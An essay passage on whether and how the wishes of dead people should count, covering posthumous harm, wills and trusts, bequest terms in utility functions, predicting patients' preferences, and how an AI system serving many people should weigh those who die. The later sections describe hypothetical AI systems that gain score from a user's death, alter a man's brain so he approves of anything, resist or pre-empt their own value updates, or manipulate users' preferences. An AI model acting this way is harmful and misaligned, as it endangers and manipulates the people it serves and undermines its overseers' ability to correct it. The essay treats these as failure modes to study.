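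Most of the difference comes from assumptions about early life expectancy. The Population Reference Bureau assumes that it averaged about 10 years for most of history, which requires about 80 births a year per 1,000 people. Random Lives uses 24 years for farming populations, and finds no record of a stable population with a life expectancy as low as 10 or 12. The lower total therefore seems more credible, but estimates vary widely with the method. Two calculations in Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* give about 93 billion and more than 140 billion from the same population data.

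Suppose that everyone who ever lived had a view on some yes-or-no question, and that the views of the dead and the living counted equally. Even with seven dead people for every living one, if 58 per cent of the dead agreed, they would outvote the rest of the dead and everyone alive combined. A law tolerating homosexuality, for example, might fail even if every living person supported it.

The real imbalance is smaller, because through most of history perhaps half of all children died before they were five, too young to have wishes about later centuries. Leaving them out brings the ratio down to about 3.5 to one. Most adults also had no view on today's questions, and many of their wishes concerned children, houses and graves that no longer exist. Stemplowska adds that we can usually do much more for living victims of injustice than for dead ones, and that our knowledge of what people wanted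 fades with time. But a wish's age alone is no reason to ignore it. Stemplowska thinks that if we knew as much about a victim from the eleventh century as about one from the twenty-first, and could do as much for each, favouring the recent one might be a prejudice comparable to speciesism.

Some wishes of the dead were widespread and are well known, such as the wish that their descendants would keep their religion. Counting these equally would still let the dead govern the living. Distinguishing wishes to give from wishes to control removes most of this danger, because a wish about how other people may live is a wish to control them. The remaining claims, about things like graves, promises and property, may be numerous but are often easy to respect.

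### When small frustrations add up

Large numbers also cause problems within a single life. In Kultgen's example, a cult insults Rosa for so many centuries after her death that her happy life becomes one not worth living. Kultgen also asks what it would be reasonable for her to do about the insults. Suppose Rosa learns at 30 that she can prevent them only by dying now. If the insults outweigh her whole life, she has reason to give up 70 excellent years to avoid them, which is absurd.

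Defenders of posthumous harm could accept this result, as many philosophers accept Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Kultgen replies that people accept Parfit's conclusion because avoiding it means giving up principles that seem obvious, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Rosa's fate is easier to avoid, because we need only give up posthumous harm, which was already controversial.

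A defender could instead rank everything that happens during life above everything that happens afterwards, so that no number of insults could outweigh Rosa's good years. But then the slightest discomfort to a living person would also outweigh any harm to the dead, and an executor could ignore a will to avoid the bother of signing a form. Calling the two kinds of harm incomparable doesn't help much either because, as Kultgen points out, the insults would still add up among themselves and could still make her life as a whole not worth living.

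The more promising reply is still that the strength of the desire limits the total harm from frustrating it. Kultgen objects with the example of a salesman who moves to a new region every three months for 30 years. An enemy follows him and slanders him in all 120 places, but he never finds out or suffers any effects. If the first slander harms him, the last seems to harm him just as much. But the salesman strongly desires a good name among the people he meets, and each move brings new people whose opinion he values. Every slander therefore frustrates a further part of that desire, whereas the cult's insults all frustrate the same weak desire.

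Boonin compares felt and unfelt harms by asking how much a person would want to avoid each. Kultgen thinks this method still lets the insults add up, and it does if we ask Rosa about one insult and multiply her answer. But if we ask her about the whole series, she will surely refuse to give up 70 good years to prevent it, so by Boonin's method the series is less bad for her than losing those years. Kultgen's own judgement about Rosa at 30 therefore supports a limit. It also suggests weighing posthumous preferences in general by what a person would have given up for all of them together, since the small amounts she would have given up for single wishes can add up to more than she would ever have given up in total.

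### What people owe the past

Chen's post has a more sympathetic example than Rosa. A conservationist leaves a fund to save rainforests. In 2100 his grandchildren use it to wipe out nearly every species so they can cover the earth with puppies, kittens and a few other cute animals. Chen also supposes that humanity will die out in ten years. The people we make happy until then would soon be as dead as the people of 1800, so he finds it unsatisfactory to care only about the living. He argues for honouring the dead in ways that require little of the living, such as visiting their graves, upholding their wills and supporting their children.

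One commenter complained that the post conflates several claims. In the commenter's view, people in the past may have been right where we are wrong, but that makes their views evidence, which we can weigh and reject. Their well-being matters, but nobody can change what they experienced. Respecting them may encourage future people to respect us, but writing persuasively about our values would probably work better. Another commenter replied that well-being need not depend on experience if a desire theory is true, but found such theories very implausible. The exchange therefore ended at the dispute over whether people can be harmed after they die.

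The example also gets much of its force from what the conservationist wanted. A reader suggested swapping the roles, so that the ancestor loved cute animals and the grandchildren want to save the rainforests. Few people would then blame the grandchildren. We therefore can't use the original example to judge how much weight a wish has apart from its merits, though the ancestor's wish may still have some.

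Chen's readers also compared the dead with future generations. The dead certainly existed, were mostly much poorer than we are, and left better evidence of what they valued. But we can make sure future people have enough food, which we can't do for the dead. Chen agreed that future people are easier to help and may be very numerous, but thought that obligations to the past get too little attention. The Blog of the APA's *Longtermism and Its Limits* (2025) similarly objects that longtermism, which gives great weight to future people, seems to miss the moral significance of the past. Preserving monuments and temples fits Chen's view well, because many people wanted it strongly and it costs fairly little. But as one commenter noted, most people already respect such places.

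### Assurance for the living

People who think that the dead have no interests can still defend wills. Parents who want to protect their children after their own death need to trust others to carry out their instructions. Each generation therefore has a reason to honour the wills of the last one, so that its members can count on others to honour theirs. Dees finds versions of this argument in the work of Ernest Partridge, Joan Callahan and James Stacey Taylor. People benefit from this trust while they are still alive. One of Chen's commenters is happy now because her partner would continue her projects if she died, and says she couldn't feel this way unless she believed he would. People may also save and invest more if they can decide who gets the money.

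The argument works best for practices that people know about and rely on, such as wills, promises and burial. It partly covers organ donation. Some people refuse to register as donors because they fear that doctors would then try less hard to save them, and cases like Antonio's could make them trust hospitals even less.

This argument gives much less protection to wishes that few people think about. In another of Dees's cases, a 27-year-old man called Tyrone dies in a car accident. His mother wants doctors to retrieve his sperm so that she can pay a surrogate to bear her grandchild, although Tyrone had been unenthusiastic about having children. Hardly anybody has expectations about such a situation, so ignoring his wishes would disappoint almost no one. The argument also gives a survivor no direct reason to keep a promise if nobody could ever discover that it had been broken.

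Dees also objects that if the dead have no interests, we should teach people this instead of building institutions around their illusions. This objection has more force against wishes like Antonio's, which may benefit no living person, than against a mother's wish for her daughter to have a home. The mother is under no illusion, since her daughter will benefit.

Dorsey offers a different reason, based on friendship. Someone who leaves his grandfather's ashes in a cupboard instead of scattering them in Baffin Bay, as his grandfather wished, neglects what he owes to that relationship. This can be true even if nobody finds out and the grandfather's well-being is unaffected. Friendship gives strangers a weaker reason to act, and for them Dorsey looks to the ties between citizens and their political institutions.

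### Wills, trusts and rule by the dead

The law already gives some wishes of the dead a great deal of weight and others none. These examples come from Lam and Dorsey, and mostly concern the United States:

| What the dead person wanted | How the law treats it |
|---|---|
| A vote in later elections | No weight |
| That a spouse never remarry | No legal force, even after a promise |
| That a certain person inherit | Courts enforce it, but usually only if someone presents the will in time |
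| That an heir marry within a faith to inherit | The state can enforce it as a condition of the gift |
| That a fund serve one purpose for ever | The state can enforce it through a charitable trust |

The table roughly follows the distinction between giving and control, except for conditional gifts and perpetual trusts. Lam thinks these give the dead far too much power. Almost everyone would reject a country that let people vote for ever after their death, but legal institutions let them direct wealth for ever, and Lam estimates that this wealth probably totals trillions of dollars. Donors have set up trusts for abandoned guinea pigs and old military helicopters, and a university may have to maintain a professorship in parapsychology because a donor once funded it. What is worth funding depends on the state of the world, which the dead can no longer observe. For example, a fund for cancer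 research is useful only while there is cancer.

The amount people owned when they died does not limit their later influence, because a trust can grow. If £1 million grows by 3 per cent a year after inflation and payments, it will be worth about £4.4 million after 50 years and £370 million after 200. The founder's influence is then far greater than any she had in life, and only the rich can have such influence.

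Lam (2019) argues that no principled argument for posthumous rights to wealth succeeds. Lam also says that the dead can't benefit from how their wealth is spent. A desire theorist would deny this, but Lam's criticism doesn't depend on it. As Dorsey points out, Lam still allows that people can have good reasons, even decisive ones, to do what the dead wanted. Lam compares the wishes of the dead to promises, which matter but don't always have to be kept. Dorsey agrees that even if ignoring a wish harms the dead, this doesn't justify giving them overwhelming rights over property.

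The assurance argument doesn't justify perpetual control either. People want to know that their children will be safe and that their gifts will do some good, and few would stop saving because a trust had to end after 50 years. Lam adds that donors don't need perpetual trusts as an incentive, since philanthropists such as Bill Gates prefer to give their money away while they are alive. Limiting how long trusts last and letting trustees change a purpose that has become useless would remove most of the control while keeping most of the assurance. Neither change would affect the mother's will, because her daughter decides what happens to the house once she owns it.

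## How wishes about the time after death enter a utility function

A designer who decides that some of a woman's wishes about the time after her death should count must include them in the utility function that her AI system maximises. The form of that function limits which wishes the system can act on, however much information it has about her.

### Three ways to write the function

The simplest function adds up the moments of her life. In Yaari's model with a constant δ, it is the sum over all dates t of

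s(t) × δ^t × u(c(t)),

where s(t) is her survival probability and u(c(t)) is the utility of her consumption. This function can represent impatience and the fear of an early death, but it gives no weight to anything that happens after her death.

The version of Yaari's model with a bequest term also gives a value to the wealth she leaves behind. In a simple form, if d(t) is the chance that she dies at date t and W(t) is the wealth she would leave then, the function gains

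d(t) × δ^t × B(W(t))

for each date, where B is the utility of leaving that amount. According to *Life cycle insurance, bequest motives and annuity loads* (2023), Yaari and the economists who first followed him treated bequests as neither a necessity nor a luxury.

The bequest term depends on how much she leaves and when, but not on who gets it. If a clerk loses her will and her house goes to a cousin she disliked, W is the same as if her daughter had inherited. The term can also penalize spending on her other wishes. Suppose she is a novelist who could set aside £20,000 for an editor to complete her unfinished book after her death. Paying the editor reduces W and adds nothing elsewhere, so a system using this function would advise against it. It would also advise against funding a lawsuit to clear her name after she dies. An economist could add one term for the book and another for her reputation,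 but every further wish would need its own term.

A function over world-histories needs no special term for death. It gives a value V(h) to each complete history h, and the system maximises the average of V, weighted by the probability of each history. One workable form is

V(h) = L(h) + w₁ × f₁(h) + w₂ × f₂(h) + …

Here L(h) is the value of her own life in history h. Each f measures, from 0 to 1, how far the history fulfils one of her wishes, and the matching w is the most she would give up to have that wish completely fulfilled. Suppose £1,000 is worth 1 unit to her, finishing the novel has a w of 25, and an editor would cost £20,000, or 20 units. An editor with a 0.9 chance of success is worth 22.5 units to her, so she should pay for the work. If the chance is only 0.7, the editor is worth 17.5 units and she should keep the money.

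This formula doesn't include her date of death. A wish to hear next season's operas still lapses when she dies, because it is fulfilled only in histories where she hears them. The upper limit on each f also prevents a long series of small frustrations from outweighing her whole life, as the cult's insults could have done in Rosa's case.

The drawback is that somebody has to list her wishes, weigh them and predict events for decades after her death, while a bequest term needs only an estimate of her wealth. The bequest term may be good enough for a pension adviser, but an executor who has to deal with a manuscript needs the full list of wishes.

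### The £150 choice when a daughter would inherit

Suppose the woman choosing between £100 now and £150 in a year has an even chance of surviving (s = 0.5) and does not mind waiting (δ = 1). If she dies, the £150 goes to her daughter. It is then worth

150 × (0.5 + 0.5 × b) = 75 + 75b

to her, which is more than £100 whenever b is above 1/3. A model that stops at death sets b at zero, values the payment at £75 and predicts that she will take the £100. If her b is really 0.8, the payment is worth £135 to her, and a system that took the £100 on her behalf would cost her £35 by her own valuation.

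Using the same model to infer her beliefs from her choice would also give the wrong answer. If she waits for the £150, the model cannot represent her daughter as the reason. With δ kept at 1, it would imply that she puts her chance of survival above two-thirds.

With a function over world-histories, b can depend on who receives the money. Suppose b is 0.8 if her daughter receives it and zero if the cousin does, and the will has a one in four chance of going missing. Her overall b is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the payment is worth £120. She should still wait unless the chance of losing the will is above about 58 per cent.

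The calculation assumes that she would spend the £100 on herself straight away. If she would instead keep it in a drawer for the year, it would also go to her daughter if she died, and would be worth 50 + 50b. That is less than 75 + 75b at any b, so she should wait even if she cares nothing for her daughter. A system therefore can't infer anything about b from her choice without information about what she would do with the early money.

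### When nobody is left to inherit

The after-death weight also depends on the daughter being alive to receive the money. Suppose the woman's 50 per cent risk of death came from a catastrophe that would kill everyone, instead of from her own illness. With b at 0.8, the value of the £150 would fall from £135 to £75, because nobody could inherit it. A woman with no interest in what happens after her death would consider the two dangers equally bad.

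*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) works out what this difference implies for discounting. In the model, humanity has a chance M of going extinct in each period. If it survives, each person has a chance m of dying. People have no pure time preference, so they discount the future only because of these two risks.

Someone who cares only about her own consumption multiplies its value by (1 − M)(1 − m) for each period of delay, where M is the risk of extinction and m is her risk of dying from other causes. If the head of a family values her descendants' consumption as much as her own, and births exactly replace deaths, her discount factor is just 1 − M. The factor no longer includes m because a descendant can consume whatever she postpones, but it still includes M because extinction would leave no descendants.

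Growiec and Prettner also consider a family in terms of its genes. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so a birth does not fully make up for a death. The discount factor for a population of constant size is then (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1 and reflects how much of the genetic code survives reproduction. The table applies their formulas to an illustrative m of 2 per cent a year and an α of 0.5.

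| What the person counts | Weight of a benefit in 50 years if M is 0.1% | If M is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own consumption | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| The consumption of her genetic lineage | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| The consumption of a family of constant size | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The family in the last row has to be so large that it never dies out by chance. A woman with one daughter has less protection, since the daughter may die before the money arrives. The model covers only consumption, but the same reasoning applies to projects. If only the novelist dies, editors can still finish her book and readers might enjoy it, but extinction would remove them too. A few wishes could still come true without any people, such as a wish that a forest keep growing. A function over world-histories can count these wishes, but a bequest term cannot.

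Growiec and Prettner conclude, paradoxically, that people who come to believe extinction is more likely become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. This is convincing for a project like a sea wall, which is useful only if people are still there to live behind it, but less convincing for preventing extinction itself. If each period of human life is worth 1 and M is the probability of extinction in each period, the expected total is 1/M, so cutting M from 2 to 1 per cent raises the total from 50 to 100. Someone who thinks M is zero has no reason to invest in prevention.

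Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, but few people would fund prevention without that belief. A weaker version of the paradox still holds. Cutting M from 3 to 2 per cent raises the expected total only from 33 to 50, so a reduction of one percentage point is worth less when the remaining risk is higher.

### Saving for heirs or for a long old age

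Economists estimate the bequest term from what older people do with their money. Many retirees spend their wealth slowly, which may mean that they want to leave it to their children, but they may also be afraid of living to 95 or needing years of care. The same savings serve both purposes, since they pay for care if the owner needs it and go to her heirs if she doesn't. *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living* points out that either motive, if strong enough, can explain low spending equally well. Even a large estate doesn't show that its owner wanted to leave one, since she may have saved for a life of 95 years and died at 75.

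In *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, Lockwood (2018) separated the motives by looking at insurance as well as saving. About one in five 65-year-old Americans die before 75, and another one in five live to at least 90. More than half of 50-year-olds will live in a nursing home at some point, and a year in one cost about $84,000 in 2010. Yet only about 10 per cent of retirees buy long-term care insurance, and only about 5 per cent buy an annuity, which pays an income for life.

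A simplified example shows how a choice about insurance can reveal a bequest motive. A woman has an even chance of needing one year in a nursing home, and values money in proportion to its amount. She can keep $84,000 in reserve to pay for it or insure against the whole cost. Lockwood reports that American policies pay out an average of 82 cents for each dollar of premiums, so cover with an expected payout of $42,000 costs about $51,200. Buying it leaves her $32,800 to spend. If she keeps the reserve, her heirs have an even chance of getting it, which is worth 0.5 × 84,000 × b to her. This is nothing at b = 0, so she should buy the insurance, but it is $33,600 at b = 0.8, so she should keep the reserve.

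Lockwood built a detailed model of single retirees, with medical costs, lifespans and public benefits. He then adjusted the strength of their motives until the simulated retirees behaved as much as possible like those in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50. Without a bequest motive, the model could not match both how much retirees saved and how much insurance they bought. Simulated retirees cautious enough to save as much as real middle-class retirees bought far too much insurance, and those who bought a realistic amount of insurance saved far too little. With a bequest motive, the model matched both. It also predicted that few people would buy annuities, although Lockwood had not used annuity purchases to fit it.

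Annuities are relevant to b because buying one is like selling life insurance, as *Life cycle insurance, bequest motives and annuity loads* explains. The buyer gives up wealth her heirs would otherwise receive when she dies, in return for more income while she lives.

In Lockwood's estimates, bequests are a luxury good, so richer people want to leave a larger share of their wealth. A simple utility function with this property is ln(c) + ln(x + 100), where c is what a person spends on herself and x is what she leaves, both in thousands of dollars. With $80,000, she does best to spend everything. With $300,000 she leaves $100,000, and with $1 million she leaves $450,000. A system that observed her only while she had $80,000 would find no evidence of a bequest motive and might permanently set the bequest weight b to zero. Its advice to her would then be wrong if she later came into money.

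Other researchers have asked people directly. *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living* used "strategic" survey questions, designed to separate the two motives, and found that strong bequest motives were too common to ignore and that many people were averse to relying on Medicaid, the American public programme that pays for care once people have little money left. Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2015) put similar questions to older people with savings and found that the wish to pay for long-term care mattered significantly more than bequests. This seems hard to reconcile with Lockwood's results, though the studies covered different groups. The findings are also partly compatible, because a woman can save mainly for her own care and still be glad that her daughter will get what is left.

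None of these averages gives a particular woman's b. A system could ask her how much she would spend and how much she would keep for her daughter if someone guaranteed to pay for any care she needed.

### Predicting the wishes of people who cannot be asked

If the woman is in a coma or has died, somebody has to estimate her answer. The best evidence on how well this works comes from hospitals, where relatives often have to judge what an unconscious patient would have wanted. People who decide for a patient are called surrogates. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In 151 hypothetical scenarios, the surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

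Surrogates' answers may partly reflect their own preferences rather than the patient's. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with dementia seem to influence whether they recommend life-sustaining treatment for a patient with dementia.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, which would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. Critics objected that a decision should rest on the patient's own values and not on what others of the same age or background want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing to train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires.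 Such a model might find an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. Relatives and doctors could then judge how much weight the email deserved.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a first test of a related system, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It compared three models that predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and the third added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time.

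That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer is. If 70 per cent of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 70 per cent of the time without using any information about the individual. The comparison with partners is more informative, since both had to predict the same people's answers.

Tests of language models have given mixed results. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, GPT-4 predicted people's choices between treatments with 69.9 per cent accuracy. The researchers compare this with 50 per cent for caregivers, but the improvement almost disappears if the review's 68 per cent is used instead. *Who Gets the Kidney* (2025) tested whether models could learn one person's moral preferences from 20 of that person's decisions. When the models had to choose, the examples raised the accuracy of Gemini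 2.5 Pro from 58 to 64 per cent, but left Gemini 1.5 Pro at 64 per cent. Simple statistical methods did substantially better with the same examples, so the language models failed to use some of the information in them. Newer models may do better.

### Where the predictions fail

Ordinary prediction systems improve because people can eventually check whether the predictions were right. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is so difficult when predicting the preferences of patients who can't decide for themselves. A patient who dies cannot confirm the prediction, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. Researchers can test a predictor on healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions, or on patients shortly before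 they lose the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues consider these the best tests available, though neither test removes the uncertainty about any individual patient.

People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30 per cent of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Suppose a model perfectly predicts how a woman would have answered a yes-or-no question five years ago, and there is a 30 per cent chance that she has since changed her answer. The model then has only a 70 per cent chance of predicting her present answer correctly, and more data from five years ago won't help. After she dies, her wishes can no longer change, but nobody can ask her about a late change she never mentioned.

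The hardest questions are those the person never considered. A woman who died in 1995 probably had no view on whether a company could train an AI model on her letters. Her papers may show that she was generous to strangers but private about her family, which supports either answer. A predicted probability of 0.7 that she would have agreed may describe how she would have decided if somebody had explained the question to her, but not a wish she actually had. An executor therefore has less reason to follow the prediction than to follow a clear instruction, and more reason to consider what her family wants.

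How certain a prediction needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose publishing the letters has a utility of 1 if she would have approved and −4 if she would have objected. If the probability that she would have approved is 0.7, publishing has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the executor should keep the letters private. Publishing is worthwhile only if that probability is above 0.8. Keeping the letters private also allows someone to publish them later if better evidence turns up.

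### AI replicas of the dead

Developers can also train a chatbot on a dead person's messages so that it answers in her style. Her family might ask it whether to sell the house or publish the letters. It would answer almost any question fluently, including ones she never thought about, and the fluency could make it hard to notice how little evidence supported the answer.

Nobody can check such answers with the dead woman, so the evidence has to come from replicas of living people. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and values with about 85 per cent accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks. But in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports a study in which "digital twins" did not yet reproduce the views of the people they copied.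 Even a replica that predicted general attitudes well might do badly on a question about one particular house.

A replica's answers also make it easy to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the woman's papers make it 70 per cent likely that she would have wanted the letters published, and the replica says yes ten times. If these were ten independent witnesses, each right 70 per cent of the time, their agreement would turn even odds into odds of about 4,800 to 1. But all ten answers come from the same papers and the same model, so repeating the question adds almost no evidence. A system that treated each answer as a new statement by the woman would soon become almost certain that she wanted the letters published, when her papers make it only 70 per cent likely.

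For the same reason, a change in a replica's answer should not override a will. The change may come from how a relative worded the question or from a software update. The replica could still be useful for searching her papers, if it shows the family the passages behind its answers.

It is better to start using the technology while the person is alive. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system under development that learns a patient's priorities by taking them through scenarios. Earp and colleagues also discuss a suggestion that a predictor could draft a person's advance directive (instructions for her future care) for her to correct and approve. The same method could work for a will or for instructions about letters and unfinished books. The system could ask the novelist about cases she hadn't thought of, record how strongly she feels about each, and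 note which ones she wants her daughter to decide. Her executor could then treat the answers she approved as her wishes and any later predictions as guesses.

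## How an AI system serving many people should treat those who die

An AI system that serves many people has to combine their wishes, and some of those people will die while it is running. Its utility function therefore needs a rule for what a person contributes to it after death. Hibbard works through this problem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

Hibbard's system first learns a model of the world that includes a model of every person. It then shows possible futures to the modelled people, who rate each one from 0 to 1. For young children, it asks the models of their parents. A future's score is the average rating:

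score = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

where u₁ is the first person's rating and n is the number of people. The system chooses the actions with the highest expected scores. Hibbard compares the limits of 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote", since they stop anybody from dominating the average with enormous numbers.

### What a death does to the average

Suppose the system serves three people. At some future date, Priya would rate her situation at 0.9, Tom at 0.8 and Leo at 0.1, for an average of 0.6. The table shows the score under three possible rules if one of them has died by then.

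| Rule for the dead | Average if Leo dies | Average if Priya dies | Lowest rating if Leo dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Count them as zero | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Keep their last rating | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.1 |

Removing the dead from the average rewards the system for Leo's death, which raises the average to 0.85 although nobody is better off. Keeping a dead person's last rating takes away this reward, but the system then loses nothing by letting anyone die. Hibbard rates the dead at zero, so a death lowers the score whenever the person would have given a rating above zero.

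Hibbard also considers removing people only after they have died, just before the system plans its next action. The system would then have no reason to cause a death, because it would still count everyone now alive when it compared plans. Hibbard rejects this option because the system would remove people on instruction, not because doing so raised its expected score. Elsewhere in the book, he warns that a conflict of this kind could lead an agent to rewrite its instructions.

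Under the zero rule, Leo's death lowers the system's utility by only 0.03, while Priya's lowers it by 0.30. The rule therefore gives little weight to keeping dissatisfied people alive. If Leo's death would raise Priya's and Tom's ratings by more than 0.1 in total, the system should prefer that he die. With a thousand other people, an average gain of just over 0.0001 each would be enough.

Hibbard's final formula reduces this difference by averaging f(u) instead of u, where f is a curve that rises more slowly at higher ratings. He wants helping people with low ratings to raise the average more, much as progressive taxes and means-tested benefits favour the poor. If f is the square root, Leo's death lowers the average by 0.11 and Priya's by 0.32. Her life now counts for three times as much as his, instead of nine. The system could still trade his life for small benefits to others.

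### Averages over lives instead of moments

Philosophers have found the same fault in theories that aim for the highest average happiness. *Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka, 1982) describes a world where almost everybody enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one man enjoys 900. A theory that averages happiness over the people alive at each moment, then adds up those averages, requires killing him. A theory that instead adds up the happiness in each life, then averages over all the lives ever lived, doesn't require this, because his shortened life would still count in the average, with a smaller total.

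Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, also insist on measuring well-being over whole lifetimes, to avoid bad advice about ending lives. This also repairs the rule of keeping a dead person's last value, because if that value is a running total, death stops it from growing. Death is then always a loss if the remaining years would be worth living, but the loss is still far smaller for Leo than for Priya. If each had 30 more years to live, Leo would lose 3 units by dying now, at 0.1 a year, and Priya would lose 27, at 0.9 a year.

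Averaging over all lives has its own drawback. Hurka points out that if past lives averaged 100,000 units of happiness and future ones would contain 90,000, the theory implies that people should stop having children, however happy those children would be. *Sum of Averages* proposes a compromise that adds up averages taken at particular times but bases the value of each life on its lifetime well-being. Hibbard avoids part of the problem by letting only people alive at the time of planning rate the futures, so the system can't improve its score by creating people who are easy to please.

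### Maximising the lowest rating

A system could instead try to make the lowest rating as high as possible, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. It would then work only for Leo until his rating reached Tom's. But Leo's death causes a problem under every rule in the table. Removing him raises the lowest rating from 0.1 to 0.8, so killing him looks like a large improvement. Counting him as zero fixes the lowest rating at zero permanently, so nothing the system does for Priya or Tom can change the score. Keeping his last rating caps the lowest rating at 0.1, so the system would help the others only to stop them from falling below that.

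Hibbard prefers the curved average partly for this reason. One inconsolable living person would cause a similar problem, because the system would ignore everyone else while trying in vain to help that person. He also doubts that the rule is politically realistic, since even the most progressive societies help people who are not the worst off.

### Ratings by people as they are now

So far, people have rated the future as they would see it when it arrived. A system could exploit this by changing the people. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that operates on a man's brain so that he is pleased whatever it does. To remove this incentive, Hibbard has the system take ratings from people as they are now. It lets a model of Leo as he is today explore a simulation of a later world and then rate it.

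This also changes the effect of the zero rule. In Hibbard's equations, a person counts as zero if she is dead when the rating is made, not if she dies in the future being rated. Leo is alive today, so he rates the futures in which he dies as well as those in which he survives. If he dreads a long and painful illness, he can rate an earlier death above it. He couldn't do this under the first version, because no living person could score below the zero given to the dead.

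Living people's wishes about what happens after their death therefore count today. The formula is slightly ambiguous, since it refers to the person's own history in the judged future, and that history would stop at death. But the procedure lets the person look around the world as it is at the end of the period, so a novelist can see whether anyone has published her unfinished book.

Suppose she is dying, and the system can spend some money either on an editor for the book or on a sports hall that two other people would prefer:

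| | Rating by the two others | Rating by the novelist | Average while she is alive | Average after her death and an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Sports hall | 0.75 and 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

While the novelist is alive, the system plans to pay the editor. But Hibbard wants the system to learn a new model regularly, perhaps at every step, and to take new ratings from that model. At the first update after her death, the novelist contributes zero to the scores of both futures. Hibbard notes that a person who gives every future the same rating has no influence on the system's choices. The system therefore builds the hall instead of paying the editor. Removing her from the average would give the same result, with scores of 0.65 for the editor and 0.70 for the hall.

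If an AI system counts only the preferences of living people, a dead woman's wish can affect its choices only through living people who share it, such as a daughter who prefers futures in which her mother's book exists. This rule therefore protects a mother's wish to leave her daughter a house better than it protects a wish that matters to nobody else.

The planned update also gives the system a reason to act early, because the best plan by today's ratings is to pay the editor in full before the novelist dies, or even to prevent the update. Hibbard sees the general danger and later describes a "self-modelling" agent to deal with it. This agent scores each past action by the values people held just before it, and learns from those scores to predict the value of new actions. The novelist's wishes would then guide what the agent does during her lifetime, including actions with effects after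 her death, but would not influence anything it does after she dies.

### The prejudices of past centuries

Hibbard defends updating by asking whether we would want today's world run according to the "human prejudices of past centuries". People change as they become richer and better educated, and he thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving their old values.

A model by Google DeepMind researchers gives some support to this worry. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, assume that circumstances change and that people gradually adapt their values to them. Each person also has an AI assistant that pulls them towards its stored picture of their values. If circumstances move at a steady speed v, a single user's values end up lagging behind them by

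v × (α + λ) / (λ × w),

where w is how quickly the user adapts, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates its picture. With their default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1), the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 for a user whom the assistant doesn't influence. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, the lag rises to 0.44. As λ approaches zero, it grows without limit.

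A dead person's values never update, so a system that let them permanently influence how people live would be like an assistant with λ at zero. The result depends on the assumption that some set of values suits the circumstances best. Tomašev and colleagues make no ethical claim for it, and accept that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. The result also concerns general values, whereas a novelist who wants her book finished is not asking anyone else to adopt hers.

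Living people may also be held to their old values, even if an AI system updates its record of their preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob never wants to see such material before he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and always wants to see it afterwards. If he is already one when the system first learns his preferences, and the system keeps following those preferences, it will keep him one. Asking him again may not help, because he may say again that he wants to stay as he is.

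Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences count when preferences change. All eight either risk unwanted influence or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. The choice among them also determines whether the novelist's wish counts after she dies. Nothing after her death counts if each moment is judged by the preferences she has at that moment, but if every moment is judged by her initial preferences, the wish counts for as far ahead as the system plans.

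*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes testing whether a person would endorse a whole course of events, judged by her preferences at a final time T. Setting T just before death would give authority to her last wishes. But Carroll and colleagues warn that judging by final preferences leaves a system free to shape them. By this standard, a system could fully satisfy the dying novelist by persuading her to stop caring about her book.

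Last wishes can also be less considered than earlier ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that some participants in a study of moral choices took fewer features of each case into account in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have stopped weighing all the information. Researchers can ask living participants which it was, but nobody can ask a person who has died, so the system should ask people for their reasons while they are alive and record those reasons as well as their latest answer.

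### Commitments that survive an update

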